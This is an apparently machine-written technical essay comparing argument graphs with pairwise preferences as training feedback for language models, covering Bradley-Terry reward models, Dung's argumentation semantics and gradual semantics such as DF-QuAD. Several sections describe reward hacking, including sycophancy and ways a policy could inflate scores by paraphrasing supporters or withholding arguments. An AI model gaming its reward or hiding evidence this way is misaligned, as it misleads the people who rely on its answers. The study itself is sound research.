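# Argument graphs compared with pairwise preferences as feedback for training AI

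## What a pairwise preference records and what an argument graph would add

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to continue text. Given a question, a model trained only this way may write more questions instead of an answer, so developers train it further on feedback about its answers. Most of this feedback consists of pairwise preferences. A judge, either a person or another model, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The resulting record includes the judge's choice but not the reason for it.

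An argument graph would record the reasons behind a preference. It consists of arguments joined by directed edges, each marking either an attack (one argument counts against another) or support (one counts in another's favour). A formal rule, called the argumentation semantics, determines which arguments to accept or how strong each one is. Training data that showed what was wrong with a bad answer might help a model learn faster, or learn the right lesson more often. Pairwise preferences are harder to improve on than they seem, though, because the current method extracts a great deal of information from them.

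### From a choice to a reward

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; latest edition September 2026) describes the standard procedure. The model in training, called the policy, generates two answers to a prompt, and an annotator picks one. After tens of thousands of picks, developers fit a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer on top, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number.

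A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, links those numbers to the picks. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that annotators will choose A in about 73 cases out of 100. The penalty for each recorded pick is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave it. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total penalty over all the pairs.

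Only the difference between the two scores affects the probability. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, so the scores show how answers rank against each other, not whether any of them is good. The preference data have the same limit. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often not correct, only preferred to the alternative shown.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The policy writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards answers that score well. What it maximises is

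average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have drifted from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of drifting. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, leaves out the separate reward model. It treats the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the starting model's probability for it as an implicit reward, and fits that to the pairs directly. The Bradley-Terry assumption stays in place.

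Preference training is still widely used, but it plays a smaller role than it once did. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which early recipes followed, used about 33,000 prompts to train its reward model. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used around a million preference pairs. DeepSeek trained R1 by reinforcement learning mostly on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and used preference-based reward models only in a final mixed stage. By 2026, in Lambert's account, recipes vary widely between laboratories and preference training is one stage among several. It is used where no program can check the answer, as with advice, explanation and judgement calls, and an argument graph would have to prove useful on those same tasks.

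Pairwise preferences also often record less than annotators provide. Tang and Feng (2025) note in *Beyond Pairwise* that most alignment methods still use pairs, even when the people or models giving feedback ranked a set of answers. For InstructGPT, annotators ranked several answers per prompt, and the developers split each ranking into all its pairs. Anthropic's early annotators marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, which training then reduced to a binary choice. Tang and Feng trained three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters directly on rankings, asking only for the best answer or the top few, and got better results than competing methods. This modest addition improves on plain pairs without recording any reasons, so a fair trial of argument graphs has to compare them with ranking methods like this too.

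### When the judge is a model

The procedure doesn't require a human judge. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a language model does the comparing. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, describes this as a change to a single step. The feedback model uses the principles to choose between two answers, its choices train the reward model, and reinforcement learning goes on as before. Human effort moves from labelling tens of thousands of pairs to drafting the principles.

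AI labels are attractive partly because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human preference costs about a dollar in 2026, and sometimes more than ten dollars per prompt, while one from a model costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. Averaging many labels reduces noise but doesn't correct a bias they all share, such as the documented tendency of language models to prefer their own writing.

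AI judges now commonly write out their reasoning before they choose, but a reward model fitted to the choices makes no use of it. Argument graphs look feasible as feedback largely because this text is available at almost no extra cost, without paying annotators to write essays. However, the text may not give the judge's actual reasons.

### What goes missing

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, and less when the outcome is predictable. If an observer could have predicted the choice with 90% confidence, it carries about 0.47 bits. Any number of different reasons could also lead to the same choice.

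Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, formally describe the information a forced choice loses. They model a person as holding several priorities at once, each with its own ranking of how an automated decision rule should behave. The person may struggle to choose whether a runaway trolley should spare their mother or a thousand strangers because two strong priorities conflict, and whether it should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag because no priority favors either. A forced comparison records one pick in both cases, and that pick may well be arbitrary. Bradley-Terry is the special case of their model in which such conflict makes no difference and no priority spans several cases.

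Someone who wants harm not to fall disproportionately on one group cannot express this in a single comparison, because the right choice in one case depends on what happens in the others. Flanigan and Si prove that a learner cannot infer the strongest priorities of this kind from comparisons, even if it suspects that they exist. An argument graph could at least record the objection, though evaluating it would still take information about the other cases. Flanigan and Si propose a simpler remedy than a graph, which is to let people report that they cannot decide. In simulations, this considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn people's preferences. Because the people were simulated and the decision rules were simple, the size of the reduction may not carry over to language models.

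A different problem arises when annotators disagree. Suppose three annotators rank three answers, X, Y and Z, and each cares most about a different quality.

| Annotator | Ranks by | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accuracy | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | brevity | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | warmth | Z | X | Y |

Suppose three annotators compare answers X, Y and Z, and two of them prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Each annotator's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, a pattern known since the eighteenth century as Condorcet's paradox. To match the majorities, a reward model would need r(X) > r(Y) > r(Z) > r(X), which is impossible. The best Bradley-Terry fit to these votes gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts a 50% split for every pair, although the majority in each pair is 67%.

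Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, leaving ties aside, a reward model can reproduce majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. They also show that with three or more annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. This second result assumes that each annotator draws a ranking at random, independently of the others, and with no answer favoured beyond a fixed limit. Annotators probably agree far more than that on a factual question with a clear answer. Some cycles are also harmless, as in the paper's example where three of four answers form a cycle and the fourth beats them all. With only three answers, about 6% of the possible mixtures of rankings produce a cycle.

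AI judges' comparisons also contain cycles. The method in *Taming the Judge* (2025) deletes them before training, which made training more stable and the resulting models better. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, instead keep the cycles and represent each answer by a list of numbers rather than one. Their model reproduced cyclic preferences almost perfectly, while Bradley-Terry reward models did no better than guessing.

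Cycles are therefore a good argument against reducing preferences to one score, but only a weak one for collecting reasons. Reasons would supply the second column of the table, which shows that votes that otherwise look confused come from three people applying three standards. A developer can then at least decide which standard should govern the case.

The most serious limit comes from the training itself. The reward model is an imperfect copy of the judge, and the judge is an imperfect guide to what developers want. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy strongly toward answers that score well, including some that do so only because of flaws in the judge or the reward model. Gaining reward through these flaws instead of by doing the task better is called reward hacking. Lambert mentions long, confident answers that help nobody, and strings of rare words that happen to raise the score.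 Typically, the reward keeps climbing while real quality rises, levels off and then falls. In one early Anthropic experiment, gains on the reward model used for training stopped carrying over to a held-out one after about 150,000 samples.

Flattery is the best-known case in deployed products. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o so agreeable that it praised a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet. Preference data can contribute to such behaviour when judges reward support over accuracy, and the KL penalty slows the policy's drift towards flattery without correcting the data. If the judges had also recorded their reasons, someone could identify "it agrees with the user" as a bad reason and filter it out. But a policy trained to please the judges could also learn to give reasons that merely sound good.

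### Leftover antibiotics

A small example makes the difference concrete. A user with a cold asks a model what to do, and the model advises taking some antibiotics left over from an earlier illness. Call this advice argument a. Argument b attacks a: colds are viral, and antibiotics do not act on viruses. Argument c attacks b: there may be a bacterial infection. Argument d attacks c: no symptom suggests one. The graph is a chain of attacks:

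d → c → b → a

Nothing attacks d, so d is accepted and defeats c. That leaves no undefeated objection to b, so b is accepted again (argumentation theorists call this reinstatement) and defeats the advice.

In a pairwise preference on the same case, the judge sees the antibiotics answer next to one that recommends rest and fluids, and picks rest and fluids. That choice fits the lesson that antibiotics do not help against colds, but it fits equally well the lessons that an assistant should never name a drug, that gentle answers are better than brisk ones, or that rest is the right advice for any illness. A reward model learns from many pairs, however, and if the dataset also includes cases in which antibiotics were the right answer, training will push the scores towards the correct pattern. The model can therefore learn the reason statistically, but it is an open question how many labels that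 takes and whether the data include the necessary cases.

The graph also shows what the verdict depends on. If the user adds symptoms that do point to a bacterial infection, d fails, c stands, b is defeated and the advice becomes acceptable again. The preference alone does not show that the verdict depended on the absence of such symptoms.

But the example also exposes a weakness of graphs. Leftover antibiotics are a poor idea even for someone with a bacterial infection, since the drug or the dose may be wrong for it. Nobody put that argument into the graph, and a semantics evaluates only the arguments in the graph, so the formal rule would accept the advice. A doctor comparing the two answers might have rejected the pills immediately, without explaining why.

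Some current methods already come close to recording reasons. One uses a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt, often weighted, that an AI judge checks an answer against. For the cold, the rubric might include "explains that colds are viral" and "considers a bacterial infection", but it would not show that the missing symptoms cancel the second item. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), which studies methods for inferring the principles behind a set of preferences, identifies the same gap in flat lists, which do not determine which principle takes precedence, how to trade one off against another, or in what context each applies. Attack edges are one way to record that information.

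Courts publish reasons for their decisions, and later judges use them to tell which facts mattered. In Caputo's comparison between courts and AI training, a precedent guides new cases through both its outcome and its explanation, while a pairwise preference is more like a ruling without a written opinion. Caputo also notes the long-standing worry that judges may reach a result first and rationalise it afterwards.

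Argument graphs are easy to confuse with the "preference graphs" that appear in recent work on training. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), at Amazon, build graphs in which the nodes are whole answers and an edge means that one answer ranks above another. These graphs organise many comparisons efficiently, but they contain no arguments. An edge from the rest-and-fluids answer to the antibiotics answer would, like the original pick, record nothing about viruses.

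### Four steps, four tests

Turning arguments into a training signal takes four steps. First, reasons are collected from annotators, an AI judge or models arguing with each other. Second, a person or program builds the graph by splitting the text into separate arguments and deciding which attacks or supports which. Third, the graph is evaluated under a semantics. Fourth, the policy or the reward model is trained on the result. An error in an early step affects the later ones. If the person or program building the graph misses that d attacks c, the result will favor the antibiotics even though the evaluation was done correctly.

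The information gained from an argument graph depends on how much of the graph training uses. Four arguments form twelve ordered pairs, each of which can hold an attack, a support or nothing, so there are 3^12, or 531,441, possible graphs. A graph can therefore carry up to 19 bits, compared with one for a preference. But if the semantics reduces the graph to "reject the advice" and training uses only that verdict, the signal is still one bit. That bit may be more reliable than a preference because it rests on an explicit weighing of reasons. To get more information per item, training would have to use the arguments themselves, for example by rewarding a model for predicting that b defeats a.

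Whether the resulting signal is better than comparisons depends partly on its accuracy, meaning how often it favours the answer that really is better. Researchers can check this best on questions with known answers, because measuring agreement with the annotators would count the annotators' mistakes as correct. It also depends on how many labels a model needs to reach a given quality and how much each label costs. If writing out the arguments takes ten times as long as picking an answer, a graph has to replace ten picks to break even. The comparison is even less favourable to graphs when an AI judge can make picks for less than a cent each.

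Resistance to optimisation is the hardest test for a feedback signal to pass, and static datasets cannot settle it. A signal may be accurate on answers that were not optimised to score well on it, yet become unreliable once a policy trains against it. Finding out requires training a policy against each kind of feedback, letting the policies drift equally far from their starting point, and using an independent check to measure the distance at which real quality begins to fall.

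## Formal theory: how a graph of arguments yields a verdict

The rule that turns a graph into a verdict has more theory behind it than any other part of the proposal. Someone supplies the arguments and the attacks between them, and the theory determines which arguments survive, but not whether they are true.

Nearly all of this work derives from *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995), which set out to formalise an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". It begins with two officials whose countries are at war. The first says negotiation is impossible because the other government doesn't recognise theirs. The second replies that the refusal is mutual. These arguments attack each other, so neither official has won. The first then adds that the other government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing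 to recognise it. If nobody answers, the first official wins, even if the accusation is false, because nothing in the graph attacks it.

### Sets of arguments that can stand together

A framework in Dung's sense consists of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. The content of the arguments plays no role, because their positions in the graph settle everything. The theory rests on these definitions:

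- A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks a member.
- A set *defends* an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker.
- A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its own members.

In the antibiotics chain, d → c → b → a, a is the advice, b is the claim that colds are viral, c is the objection that the infection may be bacterial, and d is the reply that no symptom suggests a bacterial infection. The set {b, d} is admissible because d attacks c, the only attacker of b. The set {b} is not admissible because nothing in it attacks c. The empty set is always admissible because it has no members to defend.

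A semantics picks out some of these sets as *extensions*, positions that a reasonable person could hold. Dung defined several:

- The *grounded* extension is the cautious one. Start with the empty set, add every argument that the set defends, and repeat until nothing changes.
- A *preferred* extension is an admissible set that cannot take in any more arguments and stay admissible.
- A *stable* extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

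A labelling procedure gives the same results and is easier to run by hand. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, use the labels *in*, *out* and *undecided*. An argument is in if all its attackers are out, and out if at least one attacker is in. On the chain, d is in because it has no attackers, so c is out, b is in and a is out. The grounded construction adds d and b in the same order, going from the empty set to {d} to {b, d}, where it stops.

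The set {b, d} is also the only preferred extension and the only stable one. Dung's semantics all give the same single extension for any finite graph without cycles, so a developer whose graphs are plain trees of objections and replies doesn't have to choose between semantics.

The choice of semantics matters when attacks form a cycle. Suppose the model's answer to the user with a cold includes a one-line warning about antibiotic resistance. Argument e is that the warning should be removed, because the user wants a quick answer. Argument f is that it should be longer, because the user is about to misuse the drug. Each attacks the other. The labelling procedure can't start because both arguments have attackers, so the grounded extension is empty and both arguments stay undecided. There are two preferred extensions, {e} and {f}, and both are stable.

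The developer needs a further rule to turn these extensions into a training label. A *credulous* rule accepts any argument that appears in at least one extension, so it accepts both e and f, even though they contradict each other. A *sceptical* rule accepts only arguments that appear in every extension, so it accepts neither e nor f.

The grounded semantics and the sceptical rule have agreed so far, but they differ once two more arguments are added. Let g be "the warning is right as it stands", which e and f both attack, and let h be "the answer needs another draft", which g attacks. Each preferred extension contains either e or f, which defeats g and so defends h. Since h belongs to both extensions, the sceptical rule accepts it. The grounded semantics leaves h undecided because all four of these arguments are attacked, so it has no unattacked argument to start from. Either outcome is defensible,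 but a policy trained with the sceptical rule would get a label for h that a policy trained with the grounded semantics would not.

Some graphs give no verdict. If three arguments attack each other in a circle, only the empty set is admissible and no stable extension exists. The majority cycle among answers X, Y and Z, which forced a Bradley-Terry model to score all three equally, has this shape. Dung argued that a framework without stable extensions need not contain a mistake. He gave examples from matching problems where the lack of a stable solution is a fact about the situation, but a training item with such a graph still has no label.

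### When one argument outranks another

In Dung's framework, every attack succeeds. Preference-based frameworks add a ranking of the arguments, and an attack fails if its target ranks strictly above the attacker. These frameworks delete the failed attacks and apply Dung's definitions to the remaining graph.

Suppose a cautious developer ranks c above d, on the grounds that missing a bacterial infection is worse than worrying about one needlessly. The attack from d to c disappears, so c is now in, b is out, and a is in. The developer chose this single preference for safety, yet it produces a verdict in favour of the leftover antibiotics.

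The accepted set, {a, c, d}, is also odd because it contains both "there may be a bacterial infection" and the objection to it. Amgoud and Vesic, in *A new approach for preference-based argumentation frameworks*, show that deleting attacks can produce such a set whenever an attack runs in only one direction. In an example built from three logical formulas, the accepted arguments conclude both x and not-x. Their approach keeps every attack and uses the ranking later, to compare whole sets of arguments.

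Čyras and Toni (2016), in *ABA+*, reverse the attack instead of deleting it. In their example, Zed would like to go out with Alice and Bob, but Bob won't go if Alice comes, so Bob's argument attacks Alice's. If Zed prefers Alice, deleting the attack means he goes out with both of them, which Bob has refused. Reversing it means he goes out with Alice only. In the antibiotics chain, reversal makes c attack d, and the accepted set becomes {a, c}. This set is coherent but still supports taking the pills.

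Value-based frameworks are a special case in which the ranking comes from values. Each argument promotes a value, and an *audience* is an ordering of those values. An attack fails if the audience ranks the target's value above the attacker's. If c promotes caution and d promotes sticking to the evidence, two annotators who rank those values differently can agree on every argument and attack but still reach opposite verdicts on a. Training data that recorded each annotator's ordering of values along with the graph would show where they disagree.

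In *An Extension-based Approach for Computing and Verifying Preferences in Abstract Argumentation*, Mahesar, Oren and Vasconcelos (2024) work backwards from a graph and a set of accepted arguments to compute which rankings could explain that set. If an annotator accepts a and c in the chain, the paper's rules imply that the annotator ranks c above d and does not rank b above c. The ranking of a against b stays open, because c defends a either way. A verdict together with a graph therefore gives information about the annotator's priorities that a choice between answers alone does not. But the number of candidate rankings grows exponentially with the number of arguments, so Mahesar and colleagues use an approximate method for larger graphs.

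### Taking the arguments apart

The theory described so far ignores an argument's internal structure. Structured argumentation models that structure, and its best-known formalism is ASPIC+. *Argumentation with justified preferences* describes ASPIC+ arguments as trees built from premises and rules. Some premises are axioms, which nobody can attack, and the rest are ordinary premises, which are open to challenge. Strict rules have no exceptions ("a mammal is an animal"), while defeasible rules generally hold ("mammals live on land").

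An opponent can attack different parts of the tree. *Undermining* attacks an ordinary premise. *Undercutting* attacks the step from premises to conclusion, by arguing that a defeasible rule doesn't apply in this case. *Rebutting* attacks a conclusion produced by a defeasible rule.

In the antibiotics case, argument a might rest on the premise that the user has an infection and the rule of thumb that antibiotics clear up infections. Argument b undercuts a because the rule fails for viruses, even though the premise is true (a cold is an infection). Argument c undermines b by questioning its premise that this illness is viral. A critic might also rebut a by arguing that the pills would do harm.

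Preferences affect only some kinds of attack. A rebuttal that simply contradicts its target's conclusion fails if the attacker ranks strictly lower than the target, and so does an undermining attack. An undercut succeeds however highly anyone ranks its target, so a developer who likes the antibiotics advice can't protect it from b by ranking it higher.

The cautious developer ranked c above d. If d rebuts c, that preference disables the attack and the verdict favors the pills, as before. But d could instead be an undercut, which challenges the step from "some sore throats are bacterial" to "this one may be". In that case the attack stands and the verdict goes against the pills. So the same text and ranking can lead to opposite verdicts, depending on how someone classified a single edge.

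ASPIC+ gives more control than Dung's framework but requires much more input. Somebody has to write down the rules and say which ones have exceptions. People don't phrase their feedback on chatbot answers this way, so an annotation tool or a language model would have to add that structure.

### Weights and support

The *quantitative bipolar argumentation framework* fits training best because it can produce a numerical reward. It consists of arguments, the attacks and supports between them, and a base score between 0 and 1 for each argument. The base score might come from votes, an annotator's confidence or a model's estimate. A *gradual semantics* uses the base scores, attacks and supports to calculate each argument's final strength, also between 0 and 1. The final strength of an argument such as "this answer is good" could serve directly as the reward.

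Among the most widely used gradual semantics is DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. Rago, Toni and colleagues, in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, designed it to help people score the options in a difficult decision. Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, give the formulas. The first step combines the strengths of all the attackers into one number. For two attackers with strengths v1 and v2 the combination is v1 + v2 − v1 × v2, and repeating this for any number of them gives

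A = 1 − (1 − v1) × (1 − v2) × … × (1 − vn)

The supporters combine into a number S in the same way. With no attackers A is 0, and with no supporters S is 0. The second step moves the base score down or up by the difference:

final strength = base − base × (A − S), if A is at least S

final strength = base + (1 − base) × (S − A), if S is greater

With every base score at 0.5 and no supports, the antibiotics chain works out as follows:

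- d = 0.5
- c = 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- b = 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375
- a = 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.375 = 0.3125

The order is sensible, since b ends up stronger than c and the advice falls well below its base score. But d only partly reinstates b, raising its strength from 0.25 to 0.375, whereas in Dung's framework it reinstates b completely. Although d decides the case, it has a small effect on the advice. Removing it would raise the strength of a only from 0.3125 to 0.375.

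The effect halves with every further step. As the chain gets longer, the strength at its end approaches one third, regardless of who spoke last. Adding an eleventh argument to a chain of ten moves the score at the far end by about 0.0005. With middling base scores, then, DF-QuAD does not follow Dung's starting principle that the last speaker wins. The principle holds again when every base score is 1, because the strengths along the chain are then 1, 0, 1, 0, which match the in and out labels exactly.

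Supports bring in a different risk. An anecdote can raise bad advice above its base score if nobody answers it, because the formula counts unanswered arguments at full strength. Suppose the user adds that the same pills worked last winter, and the graph records this as a supporter of a with strength 0.5. The combined attack is still 0.375, so the support exceeds it by 0.125, and a rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.5625.

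A developer who also wants to reward a model for individual arguments must measure how much each one contributed. The simplest measure compares the final strength with and without the argument. In the chain, b contributes −0.1875 to a, d contributes −0.0625 and c contributes +0.0625. In larger graphs the contributions can interact. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2026) gives a small graph in which two arguments each lower the strength of a third on their own but raise it together. A scheme that rewarded a model for one argument at a time would penalise both.

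### Ten weak objections

Suppose ten arguments attack the same target, each with a strength of only 0.2. DF-QuAD combines them into a single attack of strength 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89. This lowers a target with a base score of 0.5 to about 0.05, whereas one such attacker would lower it only to 0.4. Four such attackers are enough to outweigh a single attacker of strength 0.5.

This result is reasonable if the ten arguments are independent. Read as a probability, 0.89 is the chance that at least one of the ten objections is right when each has a 20% chance. Small, separate doubts about a medical claim should add up in this way. But the result is too high when the ten are one objection in different wordings, because the formula counts the same 20% chance ten times.

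If a policy writes the arguments for its own answer, reinforcement learning would reward it for repeating itself, since ten supporters of strength 0.2 lift a base score of 0.5 to 0.95. Language models can paraphrase well with little compute. In *Gradual Semantics Accounting for Similarity between Arguments*, Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues consider the human version of this problem, sockpuppetry, in which people post similar arguments in an online debate under several false names. They grant that repetition can be effective in a real debate, but they want an evaluation method that resists it.

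A policy can exploit DF-QuAD in a second way. If one supporter has strength 1, then S is 1 whatever else the graph contains, and since A can never exceed 1, the target can't fall below its base score. A policy that gets one supporting argument scored at the maximum can therefore keep its answer from falling below its base score, however many objections are raised. Few arguments deserve a 1, but a model that sets base scores may assign 1s too often.

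Another formula is *quadratic energy*, which *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) lists with DF-QuAD among the most popular gradual semantics. It subtracts the total strength of an argument's attackers from that of its supporters to get α, then computes E = α² / (1 + α²). If α is negative, the base score shrinks by the fraction E. If α is positive, the score moves up by the fraction E of its distance from 1. On the antibiotics chain this gives 0.5 for d, 0.4 for c, 0.431 for b and 0.422 for a. The ranking is the same as under DF-QuAD, but the values are closer together.

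Under quadratic energy, a single weak attacker barely lowers an argument's score, but ten of them take a base score of 0.5 down to 0.1. Ten copies of the attack lower the score about 21 times as much as one does, compared with 4.5 times under DF-QuAD.

Another option is to count only the strongest attacker and the strongest supporter. Naudot and colleagues list a semantics that combines this "top" rule with an exponential formula for adjusting the base score. The table shows all three applied to a target with a base score of 0.5.

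| What bears on the target | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | Strongest only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The antibiotics chain (target a) | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| One attacker of 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Ten attackers of 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| One attacker of 0.8, five supporters of 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

Under the top rule, repeating an argument has no effect, as the third row shows, but ten independent doubts also count no more than one. Another drawback is that, because the rule uses an exponential formula, even an attacker of strength 1 lowers the target only to 0.37. In the last row, DF-QuAD and quadratic energy give scores on opposite sides of 0.5, so a training pipeline with a cut-off there would reject the answer under one formula and accept it under the other.

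Published examples show similar differences. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) includes a claim about AI and employment with a base score of 0.5, one attacker of 0.9 and supporters of 0.1 and 0.2. The claim's final score is 0.19 under DF-QuAD, 0.37 under quadratic energy and 0.41 under a semantics based on the exponential formula. (For a fourth, modelled on neural networks, the paper prints 0.62, but its formula gives 0.35.) The paper proposes new semantics that scale the net attack by the total amount of argument on both sides, so that 102 attackers against 100 supporters no longer count the same as two attackers against none. This helps with crowded, evenly matched disputes but not with one-sided repetition, where the scaling has no effect.

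A more direct repair is to measure how similar the arguments are. In *A General Setting for Gradual Semantics Dealing with Similarity*, Amgoud and David (2021) add a step that weakens each attacker to the extent that it overlaps with the others, before the strengths are combined. In their example, three arguments attack the same target. The first two, "better living standards for all" and "improving quality of life", make the same point. The third, about healthcare and social justice, partly overlaps with them. Each attacker has strength 1, and the target also starts with strength 1.

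The adjustment keeps the first attacker at 1, cuts the second to 0 and reduces the third by the size of the overlap. If the overlap is one half, the combined attack is 1.5 instead of 3. The formula divides the target's base score by one plus the combined attack, so the target ends at 0.4. It would have ended at 0.25 if the similarity had been ignored. The same adjustment would reduce ten identical attackers of 0.2 to a single attacker of 0.2, and DF-QuAD would then leave the target at 0.4 instead of 0.05.

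Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues point out that merging similar arguments would be too crude. In an online debate about immortality, they found two arguments based on the fact that everyone so far has died, and one added a claim about probabilities. If the two were merged, a reply that refuted only the added claim would count against both.

They also found that when a strong objection and a weak one make nearly the same point, it is unclear how to combine their strengths. The strong version should probably count in full if strengths reflect the reliability of the sources, but averaging the two may be fairer if strengths reflect votes. With averaging, however, a policy could weaken a strong objection to its answer by adding a weak restatement of it.

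So the repair works only as well as the similarity measure. That measure would probably be another model, and training would then reward the policy for paraphrases that the measure wrongly scores as new points. Still, similarity is a narrower target than overall argument quality, and people can audit the measure by reading pairs of arguments.

### What the verdict costs to compute

Most of what a training pipeline would need can be computed quickly. Alfano and colleagues note that computing gradual semantics on a graph without cycles takes time proportional to the size of the graph, because one pass from the unattacked arguments onward is enough. The grounded extension takes polynomial time on any graph. Dung's other semantics can be much harder to compute when the graph has cycles.

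| Question about a finite graph of attacks | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is the argument in the grounded extension? | polynomial time |
| Does a stable extension exist? | NP-complete |
| Is the argument in at least one preferred (or stable) extension? | NP-complete |
| Is the argument in every stable extension? | coNP-complete |
| Is the argument in every preferred extension? | Π₂ᵖ-complete, one level above NP and coNP |

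In an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is quick to check, but a quick way of always finding one would also give a quick way to solve every other such problem. In a coNP-complete problem, a proposed counterexample is quick to check instead. The problem in the last row is harder still, because even checking that a proposed counterexample is a preferred extension is coNP-complete.

Theorists had also derived sharper lower bounds on roughly how fast the running time must grow. Many of those bounds assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The bounds that assumed the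 hypothesis have therefore lost their support. The NP-hardness results still stand because they never depended on it. Losing a lower bound does not by itself provide a fast algorithm for the problem.

Worst-case hardness is unlikely to be the bottleneck for feedback on a single answer. A graph of 20 arguments has about a million subsets, which a computer can check one by one. Hardness matters more for a graph that pools the arguments of thousands of annotators.

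Cycles cause a different problem for weighted graphs, because the strengths then depend on each other. Rago, Čyras and Toni argue informally that their version of DF-QuAD always has at least one consistent set of strengths, and conjecture that it has only one, but they leave the formal proofs to later work. A program that updates the strengths repeatedly may still never settle. Alfano and colleagues show a small graph on which, under one of their semantics, an argument's strength switches between 1 and 0.5 forever, although the strengths converged on at least 95% of the graphs in their benchmark.

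### Who chooses the rule

When e and f attack each other in the dispute over the warning, the grounded semantics returns no verdict. A credulous reading of the preferred extensions accepts both sides, and DF-QuAD with base scores of 0.5 gives each argument a score of one third. More facts about antibiotics or the user would not show which output is correct. Choosing among these methods means setting a burden of proof, which is how much unresolved objection an answer can have and still earn a reward. A developer might reasonably want the grounded semantics for medical advice and something more permissive for feedback on a short story.

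Weighted graphs involve similar choices, but these are harder to see because they are built into a formula. *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (2024) describes one semantics that favours the number of attackers over their quality and another that does the opposite. Which is right depends on whether many mild objections should be able to outweigh one serious one, and people disagree about that.

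Aurisicchio, Baroni and colleagues, writing about tools for engineering decisions, call the search for a universally best method ill-posed. They recommend working with the experts who make the decisions to compare methods case by case, checking among other things whether a method's assumptions match how those experts think.

Some of the choice can be made within the graph. *Argumentation with justified preferences* proposes a first round of argument about which ranking criterion should apply. The result supplies the preferences for a second round. This would let annotators argue openly about priorities, but someone would still have to choose the semantics that settles the first round.

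In practice the developer picks one formula for the whole dataset. Requiring certain mathematical properties can narrow the choice, for instance by ruling out formulas under which a new objection makes an answer stronger, but several formulas that give different verdicts remain. Annotators who compare two answers can see the outcome they are endorsing, whereas those who contribute arguments to a graph may never learn that five mild points in an answer's favour outweighed the one objection they cared about. Experiments are needed to find out whether they would have weighed the points the same way.

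## Formal theory: what can be guaranteed when the arguers want to win

An argumentation semantics evaluates whatever graph it is given. If a policy supplies some of the arguments and is rewarded according to the verdict, training will push it to include arguments that help its answer and omit those that hurt it. Theorists have looked for rules under which honest arguing still wins. Some start from Dung's graphs and ask which arguments a self-interested participant would reveal. Others start from debate, in which two models argue opposing sides before a judge who can examine only a small part of the dispute.

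### Hiding and inventing arguments

Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, treat arguing as the kind of game economists use to design auctions. Each arguer holds a private set of arguments and decides which to reveal. The judge pools everything revealed and computes the grounded extension. The rules are *strategy-proof* if revealing everything is the best choice for every arguer, whatever the others do.

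Grounded semantics fails this test on the antibiotics chain, d → c → b → a. Suppose the policy has three arguments: the advice to take the leftover pills (a), the suggestion that the infection may be bacterial (c), and the fact that no symptom points to a bacterial infection (d). A critic has only the argument that colds are viral (b). If both reveal everything, d defeats c, b stands and the advice loses. If the policy withholds d, nothing attacks c, so c defeats b and the advice wins, even though the policy has not lied.

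Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé analyse a chain of this shape in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*. Each arguer wants the judge to accept one particular argument, called its focal argument. They prove that an arguer never gains by hiding arguments if none of its own arguments attacks its focal argument, directly or indirectly. An indirect attack is a path with an odd number of attacks. In the chain, d reaches a in three steps, so the condition fails. Argument c reaches a in two steps, so it defends a, and the policy has good reason to reveal it.

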